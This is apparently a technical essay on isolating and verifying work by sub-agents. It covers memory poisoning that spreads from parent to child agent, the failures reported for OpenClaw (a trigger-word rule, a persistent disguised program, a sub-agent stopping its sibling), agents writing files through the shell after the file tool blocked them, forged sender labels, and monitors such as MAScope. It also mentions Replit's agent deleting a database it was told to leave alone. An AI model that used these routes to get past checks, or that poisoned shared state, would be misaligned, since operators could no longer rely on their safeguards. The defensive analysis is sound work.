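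Nobody has confirmed that the real attacker took this path from the start. The failed release runs showed a distinctive sign of a tampered cache, but Khan calls the issue-sorting job only the most obvious way in. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also describes the route as reported, not established. The last step is certain, because Cline found that the attacker had used a stolen publishing token.

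Branch isolation is little help in this case because the code never changed. Cline audited every commit to its main branch throughout the period and found none that was unauthorised. A merge gate could have checked each branch perfectly without affecting the release. A separate virtual machine for each job would not have helped either, because the cache was outside both the branches and the virtual machines.

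Khan recommended keeping the release job away from any cache that less trusted jobs can write to, which Cline did after the disclosure. Khan also recommended limiting the issue-sorting agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. Either measure would have blocked this path, but the first also protects the release job from attackers who get into the cache some other way.

Cline had separate credentials for nightly test versions and full releases, but the nightly credentials could also publish full releases. This was possible because two of the registries tie a credential to the publisher, and npm ties it to the package, which was the same for both kinds of release.

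The damage was small. The altered package left Cline's own program unchanged but also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The package was available for about eight hours. But the attacker could have published something much worse. The attacker was still able to publish eight days after the disclosure only because Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. The management page Cline checked showed no active tokens, and on 11 February Cline assured Khan that it had revoked them all. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on the page.

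An operator can look for similar paths by listing everything a sub-agent can write to, including caches and logs, and then checking what else reads each item. Anything on the list that a more trusted program reads is part of the shared workspace, even if it is outside the repository.

### What a child agent inherits

Even a sub-agent on its own virtual machine receives at least a task description from its parent, and it can receive the parent's whole conversation. Poison can therefore spread when one agent starts another, before the new agent reads any files.

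*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models this formally. The agents form a tree with a main agent *a*₀ at the root, and *E* is the set of parent-child pairs. Each agent *b* has a role *ρ*(*b*), a set of capabilities *κ*(*b*), such as starting or stopping other agents, and a memory *m*(*b*). For each role *r*, *τ*(*r*) is the set of tools and services that the role may use. When a parent creates a child, it chooses whether the child inherits all of its memory, a selected part or none.

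Three invariants, or rules that must always hold, define a correct system.

1. **Termination scope.** If *a* can terminate *b*, then *κ*(*a*) includes the power to kill, and either (*a*, *b*) ∈ *E* or *a* = *a*₀. Only an agent's parent or the main agent may stop it.
2. **Memory isolation.** If *a* is the parent of *b*, then *m*(*b*) ⊆ *m*(*a*) under full inheritance, *m*(*b*) ⊆ *σ*(*a*, *b*) under partial inheritance, where *σ*(*a*, *b*) is the part that the parent selected, and *m*(*b*) = ∅ under no inheritance.
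3. **Resource access.** Access(*b*) ⊆ *τ*(*ρ*(*b*)). An agent can use only what its role allows.

The second rule makes sense only for the memory a child starts with, because any working agent later learns things its parent doesn't know. The rule also limits how much a child inherits but doesn't ensure that the inherited memory is true. If an orchestrator has read the planted Alder page and deliberately gives its children full memory, they all receive the false figure even though no rule is broken.

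Cai and colleagues describe the worst case, in which a malicious text is in the main agent's memory and every new agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory. The text then reaches every descendant. It does harm only if an agent acts on it, and the experiments on self-copying instructions show that many agents don't. But the attacker no longer needs an agent to write the text into a file or message, a step that often failed in those experiments.

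### Four failures in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline package installed, can start sub-agents that hold their own conversations. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities by May 2026, six months after its release. Cai and colleagues tested it with mostly default settings, plus command-line access, and demonstrated four kinds of failure.

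The first was *unrestricted memory inheritance*. The researchers told the main agent to read out a file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it start a sub-agent whose only task was to tell jokes about history. When they sent the sub-agent a message containing "popcorn", it read out the file, including changes they had made in the meantime. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the inheritance is live, but a simpler explanation is that the sub-agent had inherited the rule and could read the same file.

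The next failure, *missing access control*, concerned what a sub-agent can do with such a rule. The researchers started a sub-agent for a task that did not involve running programs, then instructed it to run a disguised program and set that program to restart at every login. The sub-agent did both, and OpenClaw never blocked a step or asked for approval.

Both of these involve a child getting too much from its parent. *Memory divergence* is the opposite problem, in which the two stop sharing information. A child starts with a snapshot of its parent's memory, so if the parent later finds something malicious in its own memory and removes it, the child still has a copy. In the demonstration, the main agent read a file, found that it said "SAFE" and recorded it as verified. A sub-agent changed the file to "COMPROMISED", but the main agent's memory still listed it as verified.

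Branches prevent that accident only if the gate merges the exact commit that the verifier passed, because a sub-agent can keep adding commits to its branch after the check. Branches can also make divergence worse, since every open branch is a snapshot. If the orchestrator corrects the false figure for lead in the shared state, any branch that started before the correction still contains the error, and its agent may be building on it. The orchestrator therefore has to find those branches by their starting commits and either restart them or check them again.

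Current models often compensate for stale information on their own. Li and colleagues changed a file while an agent was working on it, and the change survived in all 99 valid runs with a real model because the agent reread the file or only appended to it. But most of the tools would have let the agent overwrite the change, so its survival depended on the agent's behavior, and a poisoned sub-agent may not behave the same way.

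The last failure was *unauthorised termination*. The main agent started one sub-agent to report the price of Bitcoin and another to track it. The researchers told the reporter to stop the tracker, and it did, although neither was the other's parent. A sub-agent that can stop its siblings can stop a verifier, so a gate must treat a missing verdict as a failure.

Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with five other models, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and all five showed the same failures. They conclude that the fault lies in the framework and that changing the model won't fix it. That conclusion is reasonable because the tests measured whether anything stopped the agent once it tried to follow a harmful instruction. But they gave most of the harmful instructions directly and report no success rates, so the tests don't show how often an outside attacker could get an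 agent to try.

Two other open-source frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, did better. Their sub-agents start with a prompt written for their role instead of a copy of the whole conversation, so they inherit only the poison that the parent includes in that prompt. Neither framework has the long-running conversational sub-agents that made the termination attack possible. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the frameworks having fewer features, and warn that the protection could disappear as they add more. The warning is fair, but it is also a reason to leave out features that a task doesn't need. For example, a research sub-agent rarely needs its parent's conversation.

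The proposed fixes follow the three rules. When a parent creates a sub-agent, a central registry would record what the sub-agent may do, based on its role. Nobody could change the entry afterwards, and no parent could grant a power it lacks. Software outside the model would check every tool call against the registry. The framework would also divide the parent's memory into labelled segments and pass on only those the child's role permits, although Cai and colleagues leave open how to label them accurately. A shared log would list every correction, and a child would check it before relying on anything it inherited.

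The last fix is weak if the child does the checking, because a poisoned child can skip the check. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the software that saves an agent's work rejects anything based on outdated information. A merge gate is a natural place for that check.

### Permissions, sender labels and stopping

*Ring-0 by Default* treats the agent as an operating system. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in current agents. They found none for 65, most of which are protections. Most of those judgements rest on documentation and source code, but the researchers tested 25 mechanisms in experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three ran on gpt-6.1-sol without a user present.

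In one experiment, researchers tested whether a sub-agent has fewer permissions than its parent. They ran three products five times in each of three permission modes, ranging from a cautious default to one that bypasses approvals. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, so starting a sub-agent for a smaller task did not reduce what it could damage.

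That result exposes a gap in a common safeguard. Eisenach and colleagues' system at Amazon requires a child's permissions to be no wider than its parent's, and every sub-agent in this experiment would meet that requirement. Cai and colleagues' third rule is stricter because it ties permissions to the child's own role. The tester in the water-filter example needs to read the draft and look up the certifier's register, but it doesn't need the orchestrator's permissions to merge branches or send email.

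The limits also have to apply to everything an agent can do. Gemini CLI's file-writing tool blocked writes outside the workspace even in bypass mode, but its shell tool did not. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Nobody had planted any instructions, and the agent was only trying to finish its task, so a check on one tool can fail even without an attack.

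Network access followed the same pattern. The built-in tools for fetching web pages in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine they were contacting, but a shell command could reach an internal machine in both products and in Codex CLI. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent did so in all five of its runs, Gemini CLI's did so in one, and Claude Code's never tried.

Li and colleagues judge such checks by three criteria from a 1972 report on computer security. A check must be impossible to bypass, protected from changes by the program it governs, and simple enough to verify. A rule in the agent's instructions meets none of them. In bypass mode, all three products also let the agent edit its own settings file, though the researchers did not test whether an edit would take effect. Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in four general-purpose assistants, including OpenClaw. The part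 that decides which files an agent may open runs with the same privileges as the part that handles incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text handler also controls file access decisions. Running the whole agent in a container avoids this, because the kernel enforces the limits from outside.

An agent's notes can also persist outside its branch. In all three products, text that an agent wrote to a memory file appeared in the model's input at the next session, and notes in the user's personal memory file, which is outside the repository, appeared in every project. If the researcher in the example recorded Alder as an approved supplier in that personal file, discarding the branch would leave the note in place. Even deleting the file would not entirely remove the note, because a copy stays in the session's saved transcript.

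When a sub-agent finishes, the software passes its report to the parent with a label naming the sender. Li and colleagues had a sub-agent include a forged label in its report, naming a different sender. Claude Code rewrote the forged label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the whole report in a format that made clear where it began and ended. Codex CLI passed the report on unchanged, so the parent could not distinguish the forged label from the real one. A poisoned researcher could use this to forge a message from the tester confirming the lead figure. Li and colleagues did not test whether a model would accept such a message as genuine, but a merge gate should not depend on that. It can identify the sender by the workspace the file came from and ignore any sender named in the text.

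Stopping a sub-agent was also unreliable. Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Only Codex CLI stopped the right process. Each product behaved the same way in all five runs, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for how often it behaves that way extends down to 57%.

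An orchestrator that discards a sub-agent's branch may leave the sub-agent's processes running. They can still write to any cache, database or memory file they could reach before. If each sub-agent has its own container or virtual machine, the orchestrator can shut that down, which ends every process inside it without relying on the sub-agent's own list of tasks.

### Private workspaces and controlled release

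MechMath, a mathematical research system by Cao and colleagues, combines several of these protections. Each sub-agent can write only to its own directory, and can read earlier work only if its task depends on that work and the system has granted access. File permissions enforce these limits between agents working in parallel, and also prevent later agents from altering or deleting what earlier ones produced. The system can also store a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do, to reveal any tampering that gets past the permissions.

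Sub-agents do not talk to one another or inherit one another's conversations. To prove a theorem, for example, the orchestrator gives one sub-agent a single file with the problem and some background. The sub-agent breaks the problem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and returns a file. The orchestrator then starts a verifier and gives it only the statement it has to check. In Cai and colleagues' terms, this is partial inheritance with a very small selection, so a rule like the one about "popcorn" has little chance of spreading unnoticed.

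The orchestrator tracks progress in a ledger that lists each task, its owner and its status. Sub-agents cannot write to the ledger, so a sub-agent's claim to have finished a proof doesn't mark the task as finished. The status can change only under fixed rules. If a check fails, the orchestrator can give the task to a fresh sub-agent, return to an earlier planning step or try a different approach on a new branch. The first option is safe only if the input was sound, because a fresh sub-agent that receives the same poisoned file will probably make the same mistake.

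The team solved 11 mathematical problems in two months, some of them long-standing open questions, so agents can evidently do difficult work under these restrictions. The count doesn't show how many errors the restrictions contained. Mathematics also suits this layout unusually well, because a lemma fits in a small file and the system can use Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, to check a proof. A sub-agent researching water filters has to read the open web, and its notes are much harder to check. The same layout would still keep those notes from the writer until they were released, but the operator would also have to limit the researcher's network access and credentials.

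MechMath deliberately shares some memory across tasks. When sub-agents keep making the same kind of reasoning error, the system turns it into a warning that later sessions inherit. This keeps agents from repeating old errors, but a mistaken warning could steer every later session away from a correct proof. The memory that holds these warnings therefore needs a merge gate as much as the proofs do.

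## Branching shared data and publishing it all at once

A sub-agent with its own virtual machine can still ruin a company's live database if it has the password. DAPLab, a data research lab at Columbia University, lists recent cases of agents deleting production databases, including one in July 2025 when Replit's agent deleted a database after being told not to. Giving every sub-agent a full copy of the data would prevent this, but large tables are slow to copy and expensive to store. Versioned data stores instead give each sub-agent a branch that shares all the data the sub-agent hasn't changed.

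### Snapshots, commits and pointers

*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Bauplan, a company that sells a *lakehouse*. A lakehouse keeps large tables as files in cloud storage, where many programs can query them. The data files never change once written. Each table has a *snapshot*, which lists the files that make up the table at one moment. The table format, Apache Iceberg, guarantees that a write to a single table either produces a complete new snapshot or has no effect.

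Bauplan adds a commit to every such write. The commit maps every table in the lakehouse to its current snapshot and points to the previous commit. A branch is a movable pointer to the latest commit in a series.

Suppose a lakehouse has 200 tables, and one of them, a table of lab results for water filters, consists of 40 files. Opening a branch for a sub-agent creates a second pointer to the current commit and copies no data. If the sub-agent adds results, the system writes a 41st file, then a snapshot that lists all 41 files, and then a commit that combines this snapshot with the unchanged snapshots of the other 199 tables. The sub-agent's branch moves to the new commit, but the production branch, *main*, still points to the old one, so anyone reading main sees 40 files. Engineers call this *copy-on-write* because the system stores new data only when something changes.

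Merging takes just as little work because the system creates a commit on main that uses the 41-file snapshot, without moving any data files. Dropping a table also changes only the list, so an operator can restore the table from an earlier commit.

These protections fail if an agent can reach the stored files directly. Agents need that access in the conventional pipelines that Tagliabue and colleagues criticise, because each program reads and writes files itself. Bauplan's programs take tables as input and return tables, and the platform reads and writes the files. Each program also runs in its own container with no internet access. Tagliabue and colleagues think the main remaining route for an attack is the software packages that a program installs, which the platform can check against an approved list.

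### Merging tables and merging rows

Git reports a conflict when two branches change the same lines, but many data stores detect conflicts at a much coarser level. In Iceberg and lakeFS, for example, two branches that change different rows of the same table still conflict, and resolving the conflict means keeping one branch's file.

*Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer method built into the MatrixOne database. The method identifies each row by its *primary key*, a value unique to that row, and compares the row's version on each branch with the version both branches started from. If only one branch changed the row, the merge takes that change. If both changed it differently, the merge aborts, keeps the target's row or accepts the incoming one, depending on the user's setting.

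Aborting on conflict is the safest setting for a merge gate. If somebody corrects the Alder filter's lead figure on main while a poisoned researcher writes a false one on its branch, accepting the incoming row would overwrite the correction.

MatrixOne cloned a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds and added about 300 KB of metadata, while a full copy took nearly two minutes and used 34 GB. Merging 1,000 changed rows into a table with a primary key took 0.35 seconds, and merging a million took 16 seconds. Equivalent hand-written queries took between five and eight minutes.

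Gou and colleagues acknowledge that merging by row doesn't prevent contradictions like the one between the town's population and its library budget. A gate can catch these by merging the branches into a temporary one and running its checks there.

### A run that fails halfway

Most data work in a lakehouse consists of *pipelines*, in which one program's output table is the next program's input. A pipeline writes several tables, so Iceberg's guarantee for single tables doesn't cover it.

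*Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Montana and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three tables called parent, child and grandchild. In the water-filter example, the parent could hold cleaned lab results, the child each filter's average, and the grandchild a ranking. The first run of the pipeline succeeds and produces version 1 of each table (P1, C1 and G1). New lab results then arrive, and the second run writes P2 but crashes before writing C2.

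If the run was writing directly to main, main now holds P2, C1 and G1. Each table is valid by itself, but the ranking comes from the old results. An agent that reads the ranking might buy one filter while an agent that reads the lab results buys another, and neither gets any warning. Even a successful run would have exposed such a mixture until it finished.

Bauplan avoids this by treating every run as a transaction:

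1. The platform opens a temporary branch from the branch that the run is meant to update.
2. It runs the programs and writes all their tables to the temporary branch.
3. It runs the data tests, including any verifier that the user has supplied, on that branch.
4. If nothing has failed, it merges the temporary branch into the original one and deletes it. If anything has failed, it merges nothing.

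| | Main, without a temporary branch | Main, with a temporary branch | Temporary branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before run 2 | P1, C1, G1 | P1, C1, G1 | None |
| After run 2 writes the parent | P2, C1, G1 | P1, C1, G1 | P2, C1, G1 |
| If run 2 then fails | P2, C1, G1 | P1, C1, G1 | P2, C1, G1, kept open |
| If run 2 succeeds instead | P2, C2, G2 | P2, C2, G2 | Merged and deleted |

Readers of main therefore see either all of a run's output or none of it. Agents don't have to manage the temporary branch, which matters because a careless or poisoned agent might skip that step. The extra bookkeeping adds little to a large job, but Sheng and colleagues warn that it may not suit very frequent small updates. One example would be an agent that saves a line to memory every few seconds.

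A run's output merges automatically into the branch where the run started. If an agent starts a run on main, its output reaches production as soon as the tests pass. If the agent works on its own development branch, the output needs another merge to reach main, and Sheng and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for that merge. Agents could bypass this approval by running pipelines on main, so an operator who relies on it has to deny them permission to do so.

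The sample code in *GitLake* verifies a development branch and then merges it by name, so the merge could include commits that weren't verified. MatrixOne can merge a named snapshot, which would prevent this.

### How a failed run can still reach production

Sheng and colleagues tested their design with Alloy, a language for describing a system's rules. Alloy's software searches small examples of the system for a sequence of steps that ends in a forbidden state. Their model has commits, branches and runs. A run writes its tables one at a time and can fail after any of them, and any agent can open a branch from any other branch. The search found a way for a partial result to reach main. With the filter tables, it goes like this:

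1. Run 2 opens a temporary branch, writes P2 and fails. The branch stays open, holding P2, C1 and G1.
2. Another agent opens its own branch from that one and adds an unrelated table of prices.
3. The agent's work succeeds, and it merges its branch into main.
4. The merge brings in every change that main lacks, which includes P2 as well as the prices. Main now holds P2, C1 and G1.

This is the same mixture that the temporary branch was meant to keep out of main, yet no step broke a rule. Continuing from a failed run is often sensible, because it saves rebuilding the tables that the run had finished, and Sheng and colleagues would like agents to do it more often. If the second agent had fixed the faulty program and written C2 and G2 before merging, the result would have been consistent.

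The model shows that the rules permit this outcome, not that it has happened to a customer. But the starting condition does occur in the product, since Bauplan keeps a failed run's branch and tables for inspection, according to its documentation page *Transactional pipelines*.

A run also fails if its data doesn't pass the tests in step 3, and its branch then holds a complete set of tables that a verifier has rejected. Another agent that builds on that branch could carry the rejected tables into main, because the tests for its own pipeline may not cover them. A poisoned sub-agent could cause a failure deliberately and leave its tables for a trusted agent to pick up. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, which suggests that leaving rejected work where other agents can find it is risky even when they don't merge it.

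### Possible repairs

Sheng and colleagues consider hiding failed branches from other users, as the database Postgres does with failed transactions, so that nobody could build on them. But then, if a parent table took six hours to build and only the child's program was wrong, the next attempt would have to build the parent again. They also mention forbidding branches from branches, but doubt that this is right because nested branches are so useful. They suggest that temporary branches may need stricter visibility rules than ordinary ones, and leave the details to future work.

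The two repairs that follow are the writer's own analysis, not proposals by Sheng and colleagues.

One option is a quarantine that descendants inherit. The store would mark every commit in a run as quarantined until the run succeeded, and would refuse to merge any branch with a quarantined commit in its history. It would have to search that history at every merge, because copying a label when a branch opens isn't enough if an agent branches from an unfinished run that later fails. Agents could still inspect a failed run and build on it, but nothing descended from it could reach main until somebody lifted the quarantine.

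Searching the history takes little compute because it involves only metadata, but releasing quarantined work is harder. If a person has to approve every release, a trivial crash could hold up a lot of sound work, and if any agent can approve one, a poisoned agent can too. A quarantine also tracks only commits, so an agent could read the failed run's parent table and write the same rows to a fresh branch from main, whose history would contain no quarantined commit. Preventing this requires a record of what each agent has read.

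The other repair is to record the version of each input used to build each table. Before merging, the gate would check that these versions match the ones that will be on main. It would reject P2 with C1, because C1 came from P1, but it would accept P2, C2 and G2 even if a second agent had finished the job. It would also catch an inconsistency that can arise without a failed run. Suppose one run updates the parent while another, which started earlier, builds a table of warranty costs from the old parent. A merge that compares tables one by one finds no conflict, because the two runs change different tables, but the warranty costs are out of date.

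This check could be a nuisance in a large organisation. Nobody could update a widely used table until every table that depends on it was ready, including other teams' tables. It also doesn't replace the quarantine, because a complete set of tables that failed its data tests would still have matching versions.

Bauplan documents a workflow that avoids merging the agent's data. The agent runs its pipeline on a branch to show that the code works, a reviewer approves the code, and the platform runs it again on main as a transaction. Only the code leaves the branch, so leftovers from a failed run can't come with it. The pipeline has to run twice, and the method works only for data that code can regenerate. It would suit the filter ranking, but not a researcher's notes from the web.

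### Speed, conflicts and limits in practice

The production figures for Bauplan come from the company itself, which employs three of *GitLake*'s six authors. According to its figures, 95% of new branches open within about 80 milliseconds, at a rate of hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and about ten conflicts occur per 100,000 attempted merges. The totals are harder to interpret because the February paper counts millions of branches on the platform, while the July paper counts hundreds of thousands. The two papers may treat temporary branches differently.

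A conflict rate of 0.01% is not evidence that the merges were safe. Sheng and colleagues explain that code generates the tables, so conflicts arise only when two people or agents change the same code at once. The merge in their own counterexample could go through without a conflict, and a false figure that only one agent wrote would not cause one.

In *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), university researchers tested other systems on five simulated kinds of agent work on a database. In each, workers repeatedly open a branch, change some data, query the result and sometimes delete the branch. None of the six setups, which included two based on ordinary Postgres, completed all five tasks within the limit of two hours per task. The two most capable were Neon, a hosted version of Postgres, and Dolt, a database with Git-style versioning.

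| Task | Steps in the task | Completed by Neon | Completed by Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Reproducing a failure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

Neon and Dolt had opposite weaknesses. Neon gives every branch its own computing resources, so queries are fast, but it took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and up to 1,500 times as long to switch to one. It also allowed only 20 live branches at once. Dolt runs all branches in one process, which makes branching almost instant, but some of its queries took thousands of times as long as Neon's. Ang, Weldon and colleagues (2026) caution in the shorter workshop version of *BranchBench* that the test conditions differed, because they used Neon over a network and ran Dolt on their own server.

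These experiments date from March 2026, and the worst figures for Dolt are out of date. DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) traces one slow type of query to a missed index. Fixing it made the query about 650 times faster, within about 5% of Postgres. A heavy query from the simulation task went from 206 times slower than Postgres to about 18 times slower. In September, Gou and colleagues reported that MatrixOne completed a simulation with 1,000 agents in 400 seconds, while Dolt failed to finish it in two hours. On the other four tasks, MatrixOne was 8 to 18 times faster than Dolt. Most of the team works for MatrixOne's maker. They ran those four tasks with five agents and 20 steps each, so their tree search was much shorter than the original.

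*BranchBench* can't confirm or refute Bauplan's 80 milliseconds, because it tests transactional databases, not lakehouses. The workshop that published the shorter version has its website on Bauplan's account, but Bauplan was not among the systems tested. The benchmark also leaves out merging, so a database can score well without suiting the branch-and-merge pattern. Neon, for instance, can isolate a sub-agent on a branch but can't merge the branch back. DoltHub (2026) adds that the benchmark uses a fixed number of workers, whereas a real agent might open branches for its own sub-agents and wait for them to finish.

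Speed and limits affect safety because they influence how many agents share a branch. An orchestrator with 30 sub-agents and a limit of 20 live branches has to make some of them share a branch or wait. Sub-agents that share a branch can poison one another before the gate checks anything. Few operators are likely to need thousands of branches yet, and DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026) concedes that current production work doesn't fully stress these systems.

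Branches can also interfere with each other by sharing computing resources. In the tests of Dolt, total query throughput stopped rising at four branches because the branches all competed for the same processor and disk. A runaway sub-agent could therefore slow down every other agent without changing any of their data. Neon branches more slowly, but its separate resources prevent this.

Sheng and colleagues expect that once branches are easy to create, agents will produce them faster than people can review them. They have experimented with letting users query several unmerged branches at once for a quick, partial answer. That may be reasonable for a person who knows the answer is provisional, but letting an agent do it would undo the isolation that the branches provide.

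### State outside the database

An agent rarely keeps all its work in a database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a Python program to try out different table layouts. If the system branches only the database, the program may still have the old layout in memory and act on it. If the system branches only the program, both copies write to the same database, and changes from one experiment affect the other. A correct branch has to include everything the agent's current session depends on.

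Ang and colleagues' prototype, Checkpoint-lite, saves the state of running programs and files together, and uses a database's own branches where they exist. It saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing container tool. Saving only the files took 66 milliseconds, regardless of how many there were. Ang and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

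External services are harder still, because a branch can't contain an order that an agent has placed on a supplier's website. Ang and colleagues suggest that such services should offer versions of their own, or that agents should practise on a replay or simulation. Few operators can make a supplier offer versions, so an agent on a branch should usually have no means of placing real orders.

### Complete, consistent and false

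Publishing everything at once prevents half-finished data from being published because the platform can check whether a run has finished. It has no similar check for whether the data is true. Suppose a poisoned researcher adds a false lab result to the pipeline's source table, recording that the Alder filter removes 99% of lead. The pipeline runs without an error. The parent table includes the result, the child table averages it correctly, and the grandchild table ranks Alder first. One merge then publishes all three tables.

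In one respect this is worse than the half-finished run, where anyone who compared the ranking with the lab results could have noticed that they disagreed. These tables all derive from the same false row, so they agree with each other.

Bauplan does check the form of the data. A program can declare which columns its output has, what type each one is and whether it may be empty. The platform compares these declarations before the run starts and checks the actual data before saving it. Sheng and colleagues explain that many pipelines break because somebody changes a column that a later program relies on, so the checks should prevent many honest mistakes. But they don't catch a false value that has the right form, such as a made-up 99 in a column of percentages.

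Permissions don't solve the problem either, because the researcher is supposed to add lab results. Ang and colleagues stress that an agent with legitimate access can still corrupt records or insert hallucinations that spread. In their example, an agent preparing a tax return could record a Porsche purchase for which no receipt exists. They propose rules on where data may flow, such as one that rejects any expense that doesn't come from a receipt. That rule would block the Porsche purchase, but a forged receipt would satisfy it, much as the planted web page gives the false lead figure a real source.

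The data tests in step 3 can catch the false result if one of them compares it with something the researcher couldn't influence, such as the certifier's register. If the user supplies no such test, the platform merges the false ranking as soon as the run finishes. Tagliabue and colleagues use a verifier at step 3, followed by human review, for an agent that repairs broken pipelines.

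## Recording where each contribution came from

A merge gate needs a list of the sources the researcher used before it can compare a figure with a source the researcher couldn't influence. That list is part of the figure's provenance. *PROV-DM*, a data model from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the things, activities and people that produced a piece of data, which others can use to judge its quality and reliability.

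### Provenance, logs, authorship and truth

Suppose the researcher in the water-filter example opens the Alder page at 10:02, opens a magazine review at 10:04 and writes its notes at 10:10. A log lists these events in order. A provenance record also links them, so anyone with the notes can find the two pages they drew on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports that outcome. The planted page influenced the notes, but it is not evidence that the Alder removes lead.

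A commit's author is only part of its provenance. Git's author field shows which account made the commit, and in Mikhalev's tests with a shared index, even that was often wrong. A correct author field would still attribute the false figure to the researcher and omit the page it came from.

A provenance record helps a gate decide how closely to check a contribution and what to check it against. It doesn't establish that the contribution is true, because even a complete and accurate record can lead back to a false claim, and a disreputable page can contain a correct figure.

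### A graph for the filter report

A provenance graph has a node for each agent, input, action and output, and links from each node to whatever it came from. Suppose the certifier's register has no entry for the Alder, so the gate lets the figure through and the writer uses it. The graph would then look like this:

| Node | Kind | Points back to |
|---|---|---|
| Alder page | Input | The open web |
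| Magazine review | Input | The open web |
| Researcher | Agent | Orchestrator |
| Research run | Action | Researcher, Alder page, magazine review |
| Notes | Output | Research run |
| Proposed memory line | Output | Research run |
| Writer | Agent | Orchestrator |
| Writing run | Action | Writer, notes |
| Draft | Output | Writing run |

An operator can follow the links back from the draft to the Alder page in four steps. To undo a bad merge, the operator also needs to follow them forwards from the page to find everything it may have affected.

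The gate needs several fields for each contribution. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches most of them to every entry in an agent's memory. For a branch, the gate also needs the starting commit.

| Field | Use at the gate |
|---|---|
| Identifier and hash of the contribution | Confirm that the verifier checked this exact version |
| Writer | Look up the agent's role and permissions |
| Inputs, with a hash of each | Find the sources and notice if one has changed |
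| Trust level of each input | Check work from the open web more strictly |
| Starting commit | Find branches that began before a correction |
| Time | Put events in order |
| Signature | Detect forged or altered records |

A hash reveals that a web page has changed but can't restore the old version. An attacker could remove the planted text an hour after the researcher read it, so the software should also save a copy of the page.

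There are three main ways to build such a record, and they depend on different parts of the system working correctly.

| | Capture by surrounding software | Lineage in memory entries | Mark in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Which agents and programs read and wrote what | Which earlier entries fed into each new one | Which agent worded each passage |
| What the operator must trust | The monitor and the operating system | The software that saves entries, the signing keys and the choice of parent entries | Every agent's text generator and the keeper of the keys |
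| Available after someone pastes the text into an email | No | No | Usually |

### Capturing reads and writes from outside

Before language-model agents existed, security analysts already investigated break-ins using graphs of processes, files and network connections, as *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) describes. But an operating system's records show only that a program changed a file, not that one agent had asked another to change it.

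In *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, Wei, Shen and colleagues present MAScope, a system that combines both kinds of information. It collects events from the agents' messages and tool calls and from the kernel, and stores each event as a subject, an operation, an object and a time. It joins the events into one graph by matching times and shared identifiers, such as file paths and process numbers.

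In MAScope's case study, a web agent downloads a malicious configuration document, a code agent uses it to update a database script, and a third agent runs the altered script, which sends the user's private login key to an unknown server. Each step looks routine, but MAScope's graph connects the download to the edit and the edit to the network connection, so an alert can show the whole chain. MAScope checks for actions that don't fit the user's request, secrets that leave permitted places, and agents that act outside their roles.

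*Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* (ICML 2026) shows that when nobody tracks where files and other artefacts came from, attackers can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

The MAScope study reports no error rates. In *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested AScope, a fuller system of the same design, on ten multi-agent attacks that they built themselves. AScope found 55 of the 72 malicious nodes and wrongly flagged two others, but it recovered only 13 of the 23 complete attack paths. Given the raw logs without a graph, the same auditing model found about a fifth of the malicious nodes, and more than three-quarters of its alarms were false.

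AScope performed worse without the kernel's records. On 645 published traces that contained only the agents' own activity, it caught 284 of 288 successful attacks, the same number as a rival detector. But it flagged 23% of the traces in which the attack had failed, compared with the rival's 10%.

These results measure how well a model spots attacks in the graph, but not whether the graph lists every input, which matters more for a merge gate. An outside monitor has a clear advantage there, because the researcher can't leave the Alder page out of a record it doesn't write. But the monitor has to run where the researcher can't stop or edit it.

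Building the graph for a scenario with about 2,000 log entries took less than 20 milliseconds, while the model calls that extracted details and looked for attacks took between 52 and 197 seconds. A gate that needs only the list of inputs can skip most of that work.

### Lineage inside each memory entry

MemLineage addresses a problem that signatures alone can't solve. Suppose an agent reads the Alder page, summarises it and saves the summary to memory under its own signature. The signature is valid because the agent wrote the summary. But the entry doesn't record that it came from the page, so an agent that finds it a month later has no reason to distrust it.

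To keep that connection, the software lists the entries an agent has just retrieved as the *parents* of whatever it saves next. Each parent *p* of a new entry *c* gets a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new text. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted material to 3 for material from outside. The new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold *τ*:

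trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

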